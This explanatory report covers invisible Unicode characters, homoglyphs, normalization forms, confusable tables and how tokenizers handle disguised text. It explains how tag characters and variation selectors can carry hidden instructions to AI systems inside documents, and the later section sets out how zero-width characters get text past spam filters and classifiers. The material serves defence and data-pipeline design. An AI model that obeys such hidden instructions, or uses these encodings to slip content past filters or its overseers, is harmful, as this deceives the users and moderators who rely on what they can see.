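# Invisible Unicode and obfuscated text in web data, and how AI data pipelines should handle them

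## How text can look the same and differ underneath

Unicode is the standard that assigns numbers to the characters of the world's writing systems so that computers can store and exchange text. Some of these characters are invisible on a screen, and others look exactly like a character with a different number. Text can therefore look ordinary to a person but contain something different in its stored numbers. This matters for artificial intelligence because language models learn from very large collections of web text and often answer questions from documents that other programs fetch. The models and these programs normally process the stored numbers, not an image of the page. Some people exploit this difference to get a banned word past a filter or to hide an instruction, but most of the characters they use also have legitimate uses in everyday writing.

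The word *pay* is enough to show the problem. Here it is in three stored forms:

| Stored form | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 | On screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin letters only | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 | 70 61 79 | pay |
| Zero-width space after the p | U+0070 U+200B U+0061 U+0079 | 70 E2 80 8B 61 79 | pay |
| Cyrillic а in the middle | U+0070 U+0430 U+0079 | 70 D0 B0 79 | pay |

A reader sees the same word three times, but a program that compares strings finds three different words, so a search for the Latin spelling misses the other two. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Davis and Suignard, 2025) notes that people may find it very hard to distinguish character sequences that a machine easily tells apart.

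### Code points, bytes and glyphs

A code point is the number Unicode assigns to a character, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. Code points run from U+0000 to U+10FFFF, and most are still unassigned. The Unicode Consortium, the non-profit that publishes *The Unicode® Standard*, released version 18.0 in September 2026. Its page for that release, *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026), gives a total of 172,848 characters.

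Files hold bytes, so software needs a rule for turning code points into bytes and back. Nearly all web pages use UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes for each code point. The 128 characters of ASCII, the old American set of unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation, take one byte each. Cyrillic and Greek letters take two, the zero-width space takes three, and every code point above U+FFFF takes four. The three forms of *pay* are therefore three, six and four bytes long.

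The shapes a reader sees are glyphs, which are stored in fonts and not in the code points or bytes. To show a line of text, a renderer (the part of a browser or word processor that draws text) looks up the code points in a font, works out how neighbouring characters combine, and places the resulting glyphs. Code points and glyphs don't always correspond one to one. Many fonts draw f and i as one joined shape, and an accented letter or emoji that looks like one character may consist of several code points.

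A valid code point may also get no glyph at all. Some characters only control layout, for example by allowing a line to break, and have nothing to show. In other cases, the software doesn't support the character. When a font lacks a character, the renderer normally draws a *missing glyph*, often an empty box, as a warning. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* recommends the missing glyph for every unsupported character except white space and *default ignorable* characters, which are those with the formal property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point. An old phone that doesn't support a new joining control will therefore show nothing for it, instead of a box in the middle of a word.

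The name of this property is easy to misread because "ignorable" refers only to display. A program that searches, counts or compares text still encounters the character. According to Davis (2008), in *Default Ignorables*, the designers once also intended software to ignore unsupported characters of this kind in general processing. They later dropped that idea but kept the name.

### The invisible characters, class by class

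The best-known invisible characters take no space in a line. U+200B, the zero-width space, marks where a line may break in languages without visible spaces between words, such as Thai, Khmer and Japanese, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*. U+2060, the word joiner, prevents a break. U+FEFF was once used for this too, but its main use is as the *byte order mark*, a signature at the start of a file. U+200C, the zero-width non-joiner, and U+200D, the zero-width joiner, control whether neighbouring letters connect and have no effect on line breaks. They can change a word's meaning. In an example from Davis and Suignard, a single non-joiner turns the Persian word for "names" into "a letter".

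A program treats each of these as one more character in the string, so a zero-width character inside a word breaks an exact match and changes the character count. Unicode doesn't classify the zero-width space (U+200B) as a space, so routines that trim white space, such as Python's `strip`, leave it in place. According to the annex on the Unicode Character Database (UAX #44; Whistler, 2026), U+200B was originally in the category of space characters, but the Unicode Consortium moved it to the category of format characters to keep programmers from treating it as a space.

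Tag characters occupy U+E0000 to U+E007F and form an invisible copy of printable ASCII. The arithmetic is a constant offset:

tag character = ASCII character + E0000 (hexadecimal)

The letter p is U+0070, so its tag counterpart is U+E0070, and *pay* becomes U+E0070 U+E0061 U+E0079, which takes up twelve bytes in UTF-8 but doesn't appear on the screen. A program can recover the word by subtracting E0000 from each code point. The designers meant these characters for labelling plain text, mainly by language, but the Consortium has since deprecated that use. A few emoji flags still use them. The Scottish flag, for instance, is a black flag followed by the tag letters g, b, s, c and t and a closing tag. Because the block covers all printable ASCII characters, a person can write an entire English paragraph in it, with punctuation, between two visible words.

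A variation selector picks a particular form of the character before it. Unicode has 256 of them, 16 at U+FE00 to U+FE0F and 240 at U+E0100 to U+E01EF. After a suitable symbol, U+FE0F gives the colourful emoji version and U+FE0E the black-and-white one; other selectors choose between variants of Chinese characters or mathematical signs. The Unicode Consortium lists the pairs that have an effect, and outside those lists a selector changes nothing on screen. A byte also has 256 possible values, so anyone can assign one selector to each value and write arbitrary data, including text in any language, as a run of selectors after a single visible character.

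The Consortium reacted to this in 2026. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, reported that outside specifications were proposing to use variation selectors for invisible metadata in plain text. They proposed eight criteria to define a *misplaced* default ignorable character. Misplaced characters include a variation selector without a proper base character before it, the second of two selectors in a row, a tag character outside a valid emoji flag and, almost always, an invisible character that repeats the one before it. They argued that software should show such characters with the missing glyph instead of hiding them. The release page for Unicode 18.0 lists new conformance requirements for variation selectors.

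The proposed criteria would expose a long run of selectors or a sentence in tag characters, but they would miss much of what a patient writer could hide. The single zero-width space inside *pay* meets none of the eight criteria. A single selector after a Latin letter counts as properly placed even if the pair is on no list, because the Consortium may want to assign that pair later. The renderer draws the letter and omits the selector, so a writer can still hide one byte per letter by putting one selector after each. The proposal also relies on drawing a missing glyph, which doesn't help a program that reads files without displaying them.

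Bidirectional controls handle text that mixes right-to-left scripts, such as Arabic and Hebrew, with left-to-right ones. U+202A to U+202E start, force or end a direction, and U+2066 to U+2069 isolate a stretch of text from the direction of its surroundings. Three weaker marks, U+200E, U+200F and U+061C, only influence the characters beside them. These controls can change the order in which characters are displayed without changing the order in which they are stored. If a file contains U+202E (right-to-left override), the letters y, a, p, and then U+202C to end the override, the screen shows *pay*. A search of the stored text finds "yap" but not "pay", and deleting the two controls makes the screen show "yap" as well.

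The soft hyphen, U+00AD, marks a point where a long word may split across two lines. It appears as a hyphen only if the line breaks there. In the Unicode Consortium's example, "therapist" with a soft hyphen after "ther" still appears as "therapist", but a program processes it as two fragments with another character between them. Unusual spaces cause the same problem between words. The no-break space, U+00A0, has the width of an ordinary space and keeps two words on one line. The thin space (U+2009) and the en space (U+2002) have their own widths, and the ideographic space (U+3000) matches the width of a Chinese character. All of them look like gaps, but none is the ordinary space, U+0020, so a phrase containing a no-break space doesn't match the same phrase typed with ordinary spaces.

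Unicode has other invisible characters. U+2061, "function application", serves only software that processes formulas. Korean has *filler* characters, which stand in for a missing part of a syllable, and Unicode classes them as letters. Characters in the private-use area, which Unicode leaves for people to define among themselves, also often appear blank when no font defines them, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense notes in its catalogue of attack techniques.

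No single Unicode category covers all invisible characters. Unicode classifies variation selectors as combining marks, fillers as letters, and most other invisible characters as format characters. A few format characters are visible, though. A filter that deletes all format characters would therefore miss variation selectors and remove some visible text.

### Homoglyphs

A homoglyph is a visible character that looks like another character with a different code point. Most fonts draw the Cyrillic letters а, с, е, о, р and ѕ like Latin a, c, e, o, p and s, and Greek and Coptic have more look-alikes. Homoglyphs have no Unicode range of their own because they are ordinary letters in their own alphabets. Unicode gives them separate code points because they are different letters, with different sounds, sorting orders and capitals.

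Writing *pay* with a Cyrillic а replaces a character, whereas an invisible character would add one. The word still has three characters, and a search for invisible code points would find nothing.

Another large group of look-alikes is styled copies of Latin letters, such as the bold 𝐚 (U+1D41A) from the mathematical alphabets and the fullwidth letters that East Asian computers use to match the width of Chinese characters. People can tell these from plain letters if they look closely, and Unicode links each one to its plain letter. Standard repair tools use these links to convert styled letters to plain ones, but they can't convert Cyrillic а to Latin a because Unicode has no such link between them.

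### The normalization forms

Even text that nobody has tried to disguise can encode the same character in several ways. The letter Å can be U+00C5, A followed by a combining ring (U+0041 U+030A), or U+212B, the sign for the ångström, a unit of length. Normalization converts text to one agreed form, so that equivalent strings become identical. Whistler (2026), in *Unicode Normalization Forms* (UAX #15), distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. *Canonical* equivalence holds between encodings of the same character that should always look and behave alike, such as the three encodings of Å. *Compatibility* equivalence is weaker and links forms of the same underlying character that may differ in appearance or use, such as the superscript ⁵ and the digit 5.

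The procedure has three steps. The program first decomposes each character by looking up its *decomposition mapping* in the Unicode Character Database, and repeats this until nothing decomposes further. It then sorts combining marks, such as accents and dots, into a fixed order. For two of the four forms it finally composes, that is, it joins letters and marks into single characters again wherever the standard provides one. In short:

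NFD(x) = order(decompose(x))

NFC(x) = compose(order(decompose(x)))

NFKC(x) = compose(order(decompose with compatibility mappings(x)))

A fourth form, NFKD, is NFKC without the last step.

NFD turns all three spellings of Å into U+0041 U+030A, and NFC turns them all into U+00C5. The sorting step matters when a letter has several marks. For example, NFC turns a D with a dot above, followed by a separate dot below, into a D with a dot below, followed by a separate dot above. It produces the same result if the marks are typed in the other order.

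NFKC makes far larger changes. The character ﬃ (U+FB03), a joined shape for printing, becomes the three letters f, f, i. "Henry Ⅳ" with the one-character Roman numeral U+2163 becomes "Henry IV" with two letters. Bold and fullwidth letters become plain ones, and a no-break space becomes an ordinary space. These mappings can also change the meaning of text. For example, NFKC turns i⁹ into i9, which is a different expression in a formula. It can also expand one code point into as many as 18. Whistler warns that compatibility forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares them to converting everything to lower case, which is useful for finding the core of a word but harmful as a general treatment.

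The fifth operation, NFKC_Casefold, is a mapping for comparing identifiers, such as user names, regardless of case. It combines the compatibility mappings with case folding and also deletes default ignorable characters. It turns "Straße" into "strasse", and a fullwidth Ｐ followed by a soft hyphen and "AY" into "pay". It is the only one of the operations here that removes invisible characters, but it also converts every capital letter in the text to lowercase.

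NFC is fast and safe to use. Applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. It leaves plain ASCII unchanged, as do the other three normalization forms, and much text is already in NFC, so most of the work is a quick check. The Unicode Consortium also guarantees that later versions of Unicode will not change the normalized form of existing characters. However, software that handles text in pieces can run into a problem because joining two normalized strings does not always produce a normalized string. For example, if one piece ends in *a* and the next begins with a combining circumflex, each piece is in NFC but the joined text is not.

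### What normalization leaves in place

The definitions imply that none of the four normalization forms, including NFKC, would make the three forms of *pay* identical. Whistler defines a decomposition mapping as a sequence of one or more code points, and a character with no entry maps to itself. No mapping can be empty, so decomposition can replace a character but never delete one. Sorting only reorders combining marks. Composition joins a pair of characters only where the standard has a canonically equivalent single character. The zero-width space has no decomposition entry and belongs to no such pair, so all three steps leave it unchanged. The same is true of the tag characters, the variation selectors, the bidirectional controls and the soft hyphen.

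NFKC converts U+3164, the most common Korean filler in practice, to U+1160, another filler that is equally invisible.

NFKC leaves Cyrillic lookalikes unchanged for a related reason. Every compatibility mapping has a label for its type, and Whistler's list of these labels includes font variants, circled forms, superscripts, wide and narrow forms, fractions and a catch-all for the rest. No label is for letters that look like those of another alphabet, and Cyrillic а has no decomposition mapping.

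Davis and Suignard's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS #39) also distinguishes invisible characters from normalization issues. It lists "Default_Ignorable" and "Not_NFKC" as separate reasons for excluding a character from identifiers, the second for characters that cannot occur in NFKC text. Its profile for email addresses requires the part before the @ to be in NFKC and also allows only characters from an approved list. That list excludes invisible format characters, which NFKC does not remove.

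Invisible characters can also interfere with normalization. When U+034F, the combining grapheme joiner, stands between e and a combining acute accent, NFC does not compose them into one code point. The text still looks like é but remains three code points. If a program later deletes the joiner, the remaining e and accent are no longer in NFC, and the program has to normalize again.

### Confusable tables

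The Consortium publishes a separate data file for look-alikes, confusables.txt, which maps characters that look the same to one representative, called a *prototype*. Cyrillic а maps to Latin a, and both Cyrillic с and Coptic ⲥ map to Latin c. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the blogger paultendo counted about 6,565 characters in the file before the latest release. For version 18.0, the Consortium used a backlog of public contributions to correct and extend the data, and removed many lines that had no effect, according to its release notes, *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*.

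The Unicode Consortium's method uses the table to compute a *skeleton* for a string. A program converts the string to NFD, removes all default ignorable characters, replaces each remaining character with its prototype, and applies NFD again. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. All three forms of *pay* have the skeleton "pay", because removing default ignorables deletes the zero-width space from one disguised form, and the table maps the Cyrillic а in the other to a Latin a. If the text has right-to-left parts, the program first puts the characters in the order they would appear on screen.

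Mixed alphabets are often the easiest sign to detect. "Paypal" with one Cyrillic а mixes two scripts within a word, which few legitimate words do. But a test for mixed scripts misses "ѕсоре", which looks like English "scope" and is written entirely in Cyrillic letters. The skeleton test catches it, but also flags a lot of legitimate text because so many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike. The Consortium suggests considering the context. For example, a Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" is suspicious before .com but unremarkable in a domain name that ends in .рф, the Cyrillic ending for Russia.

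A skeleton is only for comparing strings. The Unicode Consortium likens it to a hash code, an intermediate value that nobody should display, and warns that it can change between Unicode versions. The table maps the digit 1 to the small letter l, so a program that applied the whole table to a document would replace every 1 with an l, turning "A1" into "Al". The table also disagrees with NFKC on 31 characters, as paultendo found. For example, it maps the old long s, ſ, to the f it resembles, while NFKC maps it to an ordinary s. The result can therefore depend on which a program applies first.

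The operations differ on these characters as follows:

| Stored character | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space, U+200B | no change | no change | deletes it | deletes it |
| Tag letter p, U+E0070 | no change | no change | deletes it | deletes it |
| Variation selector, U+FE0F | no change | no change | deletes it | deletes it |
| Soft hyphen, U+00AD | no change | no change | deletes it | deletes it |
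| No-break space, U+00A0 | no change | ordinary space | ordinary space | ordinary space |
| Bold 𝐚, U+1D41A | no change | a | a | a |
| Cyrillic а, U+0430 | no change | no change | no change | Latin a |
| Long s, U+017F | no change | s | s | f |
| Digit 1, U+0031 | no change | no change | no change | l |

In the following chapters, *stripping* means deleting chosen invisible characters, *folding* means replacing homoglyphs using a table, and *cleaning* covers stripping, folding and normalization.

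### What an obfuscator may want

People who disguise text in these ways have different aims, and the aim determines which characters they need.

Some people disguise words so that a program misses them but people can still read them. A spammer might write *pay* with a Cyrillic а, hoping to get it past a filter. Changing one character per word is enough, and almost any of these classes of character will work. The disguise also changes the tokens, the numbered units that a language model's software splits its input into.

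Others want a program to read something that people cannot see. The hidden characters then have to encode a message that software can recover, which a stray zero-width space does not do. Tag characters can do this because they map directly to ASCII characters, and variation selectors can because there is one for each value of a byte. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes adversaries who hide malicious code this way, and others who place invisible instructions to AI systems in emails and documents.

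Invisible characters can also help someone recognise a text later. A publisher can scatter them through an article in a pattern that nobody else would produce, then look for that pattern in copies. The metadata schemes that alarmed Freytag and colleagues also rely on plain text's ability to carry unseen data. The publisher's characters only have to survive copying; they don't need to spell anything or interfere with matching. They often do survive, because copying text usually copies its code points rather than an image of it.

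Stripping invisible characters restores the spammer's word if it was disguised with a zero-width space, but not if it was disguised with a Cyrillic letter. It removes a hidden instruction, along with the evidence that someone planted one. It also removes the publisher's mark, which could help trace where the text went.

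## How tokenizers read invisible and look-alike characters

Before a language model processes text, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts it into pieces (tokens) and gives each piece its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model looks up a row of learned values, an *embedding*, for each number and does all its further calculations with those values. The number contains no information about what a character looks like. The three forms of *pay* therefore normally reach the model as three different sequences of numbers, and the model can treat them as the same word only if it learned during training that they are related.

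### From characters to tokens

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 popular tokenizers, nine of which use byte-pair encoding (BPE). A BPE training program splits a large sample of text into small units, joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in several pieces. In *byte-level* BPE, the starting units are the 256 possible values of a byte.

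Once the vocabulary exists, a byte-level tokenizer handles an unfamiliar character in these steps:

1. It may normalize the text, for example to NFC. Ten of the 14 tokenizers skip this step.
2. It *pretokenizes* the text, which means cutting it into chunks such as words, numbers and runs of punctuation. In most tokenizers, no token can extend across the border between two chunks.
3. Within each chunk, it starts from single bytes and joins neighbours, in the order in which training added the pairs.
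4. Any byte that no merge has joined to another becomes a token of its own.

A three-byte character such as the zero-width space can therefore take between one and three tokens, and a four-byte tag character up to four.

Other tokenizers start from whole characters and need a special rule for characters outside their vocabulary. With *byte fallback*, the vocabulary includes 256 tokens, one for each byte value, which the tokenizer uses to spell out a missing character. Without it, the tokenizer may insert a single "unknown" token, as the tokenizer for Google's older mBERT model does, or skip the character, as TokenMonster does. An unknown token indicates that something was there but doesn't identify it.

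Even a byte-level tokenizer cannot fully encode a text that contains a byte missing from its vocabulary. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, found missing bytes in several tokenizers they had trained without listing the bytes in advance. The tokenizers lacked 32 of the 128 byte values tested: almost all the ASCII control characters, and the left brace.

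### One word in GPT-2's tokenizer

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a byte-level BPE tokenizer with 50,257 tokens and no normalization. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) marks text with homoglyphs and lists GPT-2's token numbers for the word "have" with and without them. The last row below follows from GPT-2's pretokenization rules. In each case, the first token includes the space before the word.

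| Stored form | Chunks | Tokens | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin letters only | 1 | have | 423 |
| Cyrillic а | 1 | h, а, ve | 289, 16142, 303 |
| Cyrillic а and е | 1 | h, а, v, е | 289, 16142, 85, 16843 |
| Zero-width space after "ha" | 3 | at least three | depends on the merges |

For the clean word "have", the tokenizer starts with five bytes, one for the space and four for the letters. It joins the space to h and v to e, and further merges produce the single token 423. Cyrillic а has two bytes, D0 B0, which GPT-2 joins into one token because they often occur together in Cyrillic text. But the vocabulary has no token for a Latin h followed by a Cyrillic а, so the merging stops there. The pretokenizer treats both characters as letters, so it doesn't separate the two alphabets.

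The zero-width space disrupts the process one step earlier, during pretokenization. It isn't a letter, so the pretokenizer puts it in its own chunk between "ha" and "ve". Merges can't cross chunk boundaries, so the word takes at least three tokens even though its letters are unchanged.

A tokenizer can split a very short word in the middle of a character. In another example from Wei and colleagues, the word "a" is normally token 257, but it becomes tokens 12466 and 108 when written with the Cyrillic letter. The first token combines the space before the word with the byte D0, and the second is the byte B0 alone, so neither contains a whole letter.

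Wei and colleagues describe the result as a common word broken into rare subwords. Some of the pieces, such as "ve", are common on their own, but this sequence will rarely appear in place of "have" in a model's training data.

### SentencePiece's default rules

Kudo and Richardson (2018) presented SentencePiece, a free tokenizer from Google, as a tool for machine translation and other neural text processing that needs no language-specific rules. It first normalizes the text and replaces each space with the visible symbol ▁ (U+2581), so that a space is treated like any other character. It then splits the whole sentence into pieces without first finding the words, which is useful for Japanese and Chinese. It can do this with BPE or with *unigram*, a method whose training starts with a large set of candidate pieces and removes the least useful ones.

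The 2018 version of SentencePiece converts text to NFKC by default, whereas byte-level tokenizers usually apply only NFC or no normalization. This is probably because they start from different units. In a vocabulary built from whole characters, each fullwidth or bold copy of a letter either takes up an entry or is left out. Kudo and Richardson give the example of fullwidth Latin letters in Japanese text, which NFKC converts to plain ones. A byte-level tokenizer can represent every such letter by its bytes, and without normalization it can also reproduce the input exactly, as source code often requires.

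SentencePiece carries out NFKC with a table of replacements and always applies the longest one that fits. This covers only part of the standard procedure, because sorting combining marks into a fixed order is hard to express as a table. SentencePiece stores the table in the same file as the vocabulary, so a tokenizer keeps its rules even when Unicode or the software changes. Kudo and Richardson call the design "lossless tokenization" and define it as follows:

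Decode(Encode(Normalize(text))) = Normalize(text)

The equation promises to restore the normalized text, which may differ from the original. If someone enters i⁹, the tokenizer returns i9.

Developers can also change the default. Altıntaş and colleagues list three models whose tokenizers use SentencePiece pretokenization (Phi-3, Gemma-2 and XGLM), and only XGLM's applies NFKC. They also report that XGLM's tokenizer replaces or removes zero-width characters. Standard NFKC does neither, so this must come from extra rules, which SentencePiece lets developers add to the table. Finding out what a particular tokenizer does to a character therefore requires testing it or reading its configuration.

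### Ten tokenizers and 130 invisible characters

In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) tested which invisible characters they could use to build data marks. They took the 235 code points that Unicode classifies as control or format characters and displayed each one in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. They kept the 130 that showed nothing and didn't disturb the layout. The original 235 don't include variation selectors or the Korean fillers, which belong to other categories.

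They first ran each character alone through each tokenizer to see whether it produced any tokens. Then they inserted the character between the letter A and a space and counted the extra tokens. The table shows how many of the 130 characters fell into each group.

| Tokenizer | 4 extra tokens | 3 extra | 2 extra | 1 extra | None extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 42 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 106 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
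| DeepSeek-R1 | 96 | 9 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 105 | 13 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 105 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RoBERTa, OPT and GPT-Neo (same counts for each) | 95 | 12 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Flan-T5-small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 124 | 6 (merged with the A) |
| T5-small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 124 | 6 (ignored) |

Of the ten tokenizers, only the one for T5-small, an older Google model, ignored any characters, and it ignored just six. The other nine produced at least one token for every character. Developers therefore can't rely on the tokenizer to remove invisible characters from a model's input.

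The many characters that produced three or four extra tokens are probably mostly tag characters, since Unicode classifies 97 tag characters as format characters and each takes four bytes. GPT-4o's tokenizer is newer and has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4's, but it produced four extra tokens for 64 characters, while GPT-4's never produced more than three extra.

The T5 results may support a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that tokenizers consistently recognize invisible characters. Both T5 tokenizers added exactly one token for each of 124 different characters. An unknown token would produce this pattern, and T5's vocabulary is known to lack some characters, such as curly braces. If the extra token is the unknown token, it shows that a character was present but not which one, so any message encoded in a series of these characters is lost.

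The T5 results also affect a comparison with emoji. Li and colleagues ran the same test on 1,376 emoji and found that about 22% of invisible characters and 21% of emoji added exactly one token. They take this as a sign that tokenizers handle invisible characters about as efficiently as emoji. But the two T5 tokenizers account for 248 of the 286 cases that make up the 22%. In the other eight tokenizers, only 38 of 1,040 cases, or less than 4%, added a single token. Most invisible characters in this test therefore take more than one token each in modern tokenizers, at least when they occur singly. A long run may take fewer tokens per character if the vocabulary contains tokens for repeated sequences.

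### Effects on a model's answers

Different tokens don't necessarily lead to wrong answers. To measure the effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about one billion parameters each, one for each tokenizer. The models had the same architecture, the same starting values and the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text, and each trained on about 100 billion tokens. The researchers then gave them easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is", in clean and altered versions. They report the relative loss of accuracy:

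drop = (clean accuracy − altered accuracy) / clean accuracy

A model that answers 95% of the clean questions correctly and has a drop of 0.59 gets about 39% of the altered ones right, while guessing among four answers would give 25%. A negative drop means that the model did better on the altered text. These are the results for the tokenizers with the most distinctive rules, with GPT-4o's for comparison:

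| Tokenizer | Normalization | Zero-width characters | Homoglyphs (English) | Zero-width (Farsi) | Zero-width (Chinese) | Styled letters (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | NFKC | replaces or removes | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| mBERT | none | replaces or removes | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-3 | NFC | keeps | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Aya | NFC | keeps | 0.28 | 0.23 | −0.14 | 0.63 |
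| TokenMonster | NFD | keeps | 0.09 | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | none | keeps | 0.14 | 0.23 | −0.03 | 0.62 |
| Average of all 14 | | | 0.11 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.59 |

Styled letters, such as fullwidth, circled and superscript ones, did by far the most damage. XGLM's model lost 0.09 on them, while the other 13 lost between 0.58 and 0.67. XGLM's tokenizer also differs from the others in vocabulary, method and treatment of spaces, and Altıntaş and colleagues caution that their design can't isolate the effect of any one of these choices. But NFKC fairly clearly explains XGLM's smaller loss, because it converts styled letters to plain ones before the model receives them, making the altered question nearly identical to the clean one. On a second set of changes that NFKC can't undo, including upside-down letters and extra accents, XGLM's model had the largest average drop of all, 0.53. A model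 with this tokenizer also can't write superscripts or distinguish them from ordinary digits.

Normalization explains the homoglyph results less well. XGLM and Phi-3 both had a drop of only 0.03, although XGLM's tokenizer uses NFKC and Phi-3's applies no normalization. NFKC leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged anyway. Aya and Qwen-3 had drops of 0.28 and 0.11, even though both of their tokenizers use NFC. Something other than the normalization form must explain these differences.

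Zero-width characters caused a clear loss in Farsi but none on average in Chinese. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that Farsi is more sensitive because its writers use both spaces and zero-width joining controls, so a misplaced invisible character can interfere with either. mBERT, whose tokenizer replaces or removes these characters, had the smallest Farsi drop (0.09). XGLM's tokenizer does the same, but its model did no better than the BLOOM (0.17) and TokenMonster (0.18) models, whose tokenizers keep them. This is weak evidence for removing the characters, and removal would also delete the non-joiners that Farsi spelling needs. Each language has only 40 base questions, so small differences between tokenizers may be due to chance.

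Larger models don't necessarily handle styled text better. With Llama-3.2's tokenizer, models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters had drops of 0.57, 0.59 and 0.60 on it. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more than size or training, but their tests of published models make this less certain. The published Qwen3-8B had a drop of 0.30, compared with 0.57 for the small model with the Qwen-3 tokenizer. Qwen3-8B is larger and trained on far more text, so we can't tell which difference helped, but a model can evidently learn to read many styled letters without normalization. The 14 small models may therefore overstate the problem for the commercial models of 2026.

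### What NFC does for ordinary text

Meister and colleagues isolated the effect of NFC more directly. In October 2026 they reported on 54 tokenizers, each with its own 1.27-billion-parameter model trained on about 9.2 billion tokens. The training text included 31 languages in 11 writing systems. Their main measure is *bits per byte*, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions. Lower values mean better predictions. They divided by the byte count of the original text because normalization can change a text's length.

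The tokenizers in each of three pairs differed only in whether they applied NFC. On sentences in all 31 languages, with each language weighted equally, NFC lowered average bits per byte by 0.0019, 0.0036 and 0.0038. The two larger differences exceed what random variation between training runs would normally produce. On held-out text with the same language proportions as the training data, where English has the largest share, none of the three differences exceeded that variation.

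These effects are small. Training the tokenizer only on English text raised the 31-language average by 0.0386, about ten times the largest effect of NFC. The gain from NFC might come mainly from languages with less training text, which count for more in the equally weighted average. But the two test sets also contain different kinds of text, which could explain the contrast. Meister and colleagues did find that languages with less training text, such as Tamil and Bengali, tend to be more sensitive to the choice of tokenizer, although that result covers all the differences between tokenizers, not just NFC.

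The study has no such estimate for NFD because only one of the 54 tokenizers uses it, and that tokenizer also has its own pretokenization rules, deletes several control characters and converts unusual spaces to ordinary ones. The NFC results suggest that using NFC inside the tokenizer does no measurable harm on average, but they aren't evidence about disguised text, since NFC leaves both invisible characters and homoglyphs in place.

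### Do tag characters resemble ASCII?

Tag characters can carry readable English, and a common explanation for how models read them is that their bytes resemble ASCII. The bytes can be checked directly:

| Character | ASCII byte | Bytes of the tag character |
|---|---|---|
| p | 70 | F3 A0 81 B0 |
| a | 61 | F3 A0 81 A1 |
| y | 79 | F3 A0 81 B9 |
| q | 71 | F3 A0 81 B1 |
| 1 | 31 | F3 A0 80 B1 |

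None of the tag bytes is an ASCII byte, because every byte of a multi-byte character in UTF-8 has a value of at least hexadecimal 80. But the last byte can be calculated from the ASCII byte by adding hexadecimal 40 for letters or 80 for digits. The tag versions of q and 1 therefore end in the same byte and differ only in the one before it.

A model has no direct access to this arithmetic because it receives token numbers, which developers or training programs assign without regard to byte values. For example, GPT-2's number for the letter v is 85, while its ASCII code is 118 in decimal. The token numbers don't show that B0 and 70 are similar, or that Cyrillic а and Latin a look alike.

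More plausibly, the model learns which tag character stands for which letter as it would learn a simple substitution cipher. If the tokenizer splits each tag character into bytes, each letter always produces the same short series of tokens, and only the last one or two tokens differ between letters. Training text that contains tag characters alongside their meaning, such as emoji flags or pages about Unicode, could then teach the model which series stands for which letter. The counts by Li and colleagues show that the necessary tokens reach the model in most tokenizers, but not how the model interprets them, so the cipher explanation remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it by training otherwise identical models with and without examples of tag characters and comparing how well they decode new messages. Whether a model obeys a message it has decoded depends on more than the tokenizer.

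## Evading spam filters, moderation classifiers and search engines

Spam filters, moderation systems and search engines all have to recognise words, and some writers disguise their text to prevent this. Spammers have used invisible characters to do so for years. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) mentions that in 2018 the developers of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, discussed zero-width characters in extortion emails. That same year, attackers got phishing links past Microsoft's protection for Office 365 by putting zero-width characters inside the web addresses, according to *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021).

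### How a filter misses a word

The simplest filters compare strings, so a rule that searches for "funding" misses the word if a sender inserts one invisible character into it or replaces the i with the Cyrillic letter і.

A learned classifier calculates a spam score from all the tokens in a message. The usual tokens for "funding" raise the score because they appeared in many loan scams in the training data. If an invisible character splits the word, the classifier receives an unfamiliar sequence of tokens that adds little to the score. The rest of the message still counts, so splitting one word may not be enough to get the message through.

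The damage depends on how the classifier divides text and how it handles unknown units. Pajola and Conti trained small neural networks to tell positive from negative tweets. They inserted zero-width characters into the negative words of about 75,000 negative tweets, either one in the middle of each word or one between each pair of adjacent letters. The table shows the share of these tweets that each network misclassified as positive.

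| Units of text | Unknown units | Unaltered | One per negative word | Between all its letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | dropped | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Words | become an "unknown" token | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Characters | become an "unknown" token | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Characters | dropped | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

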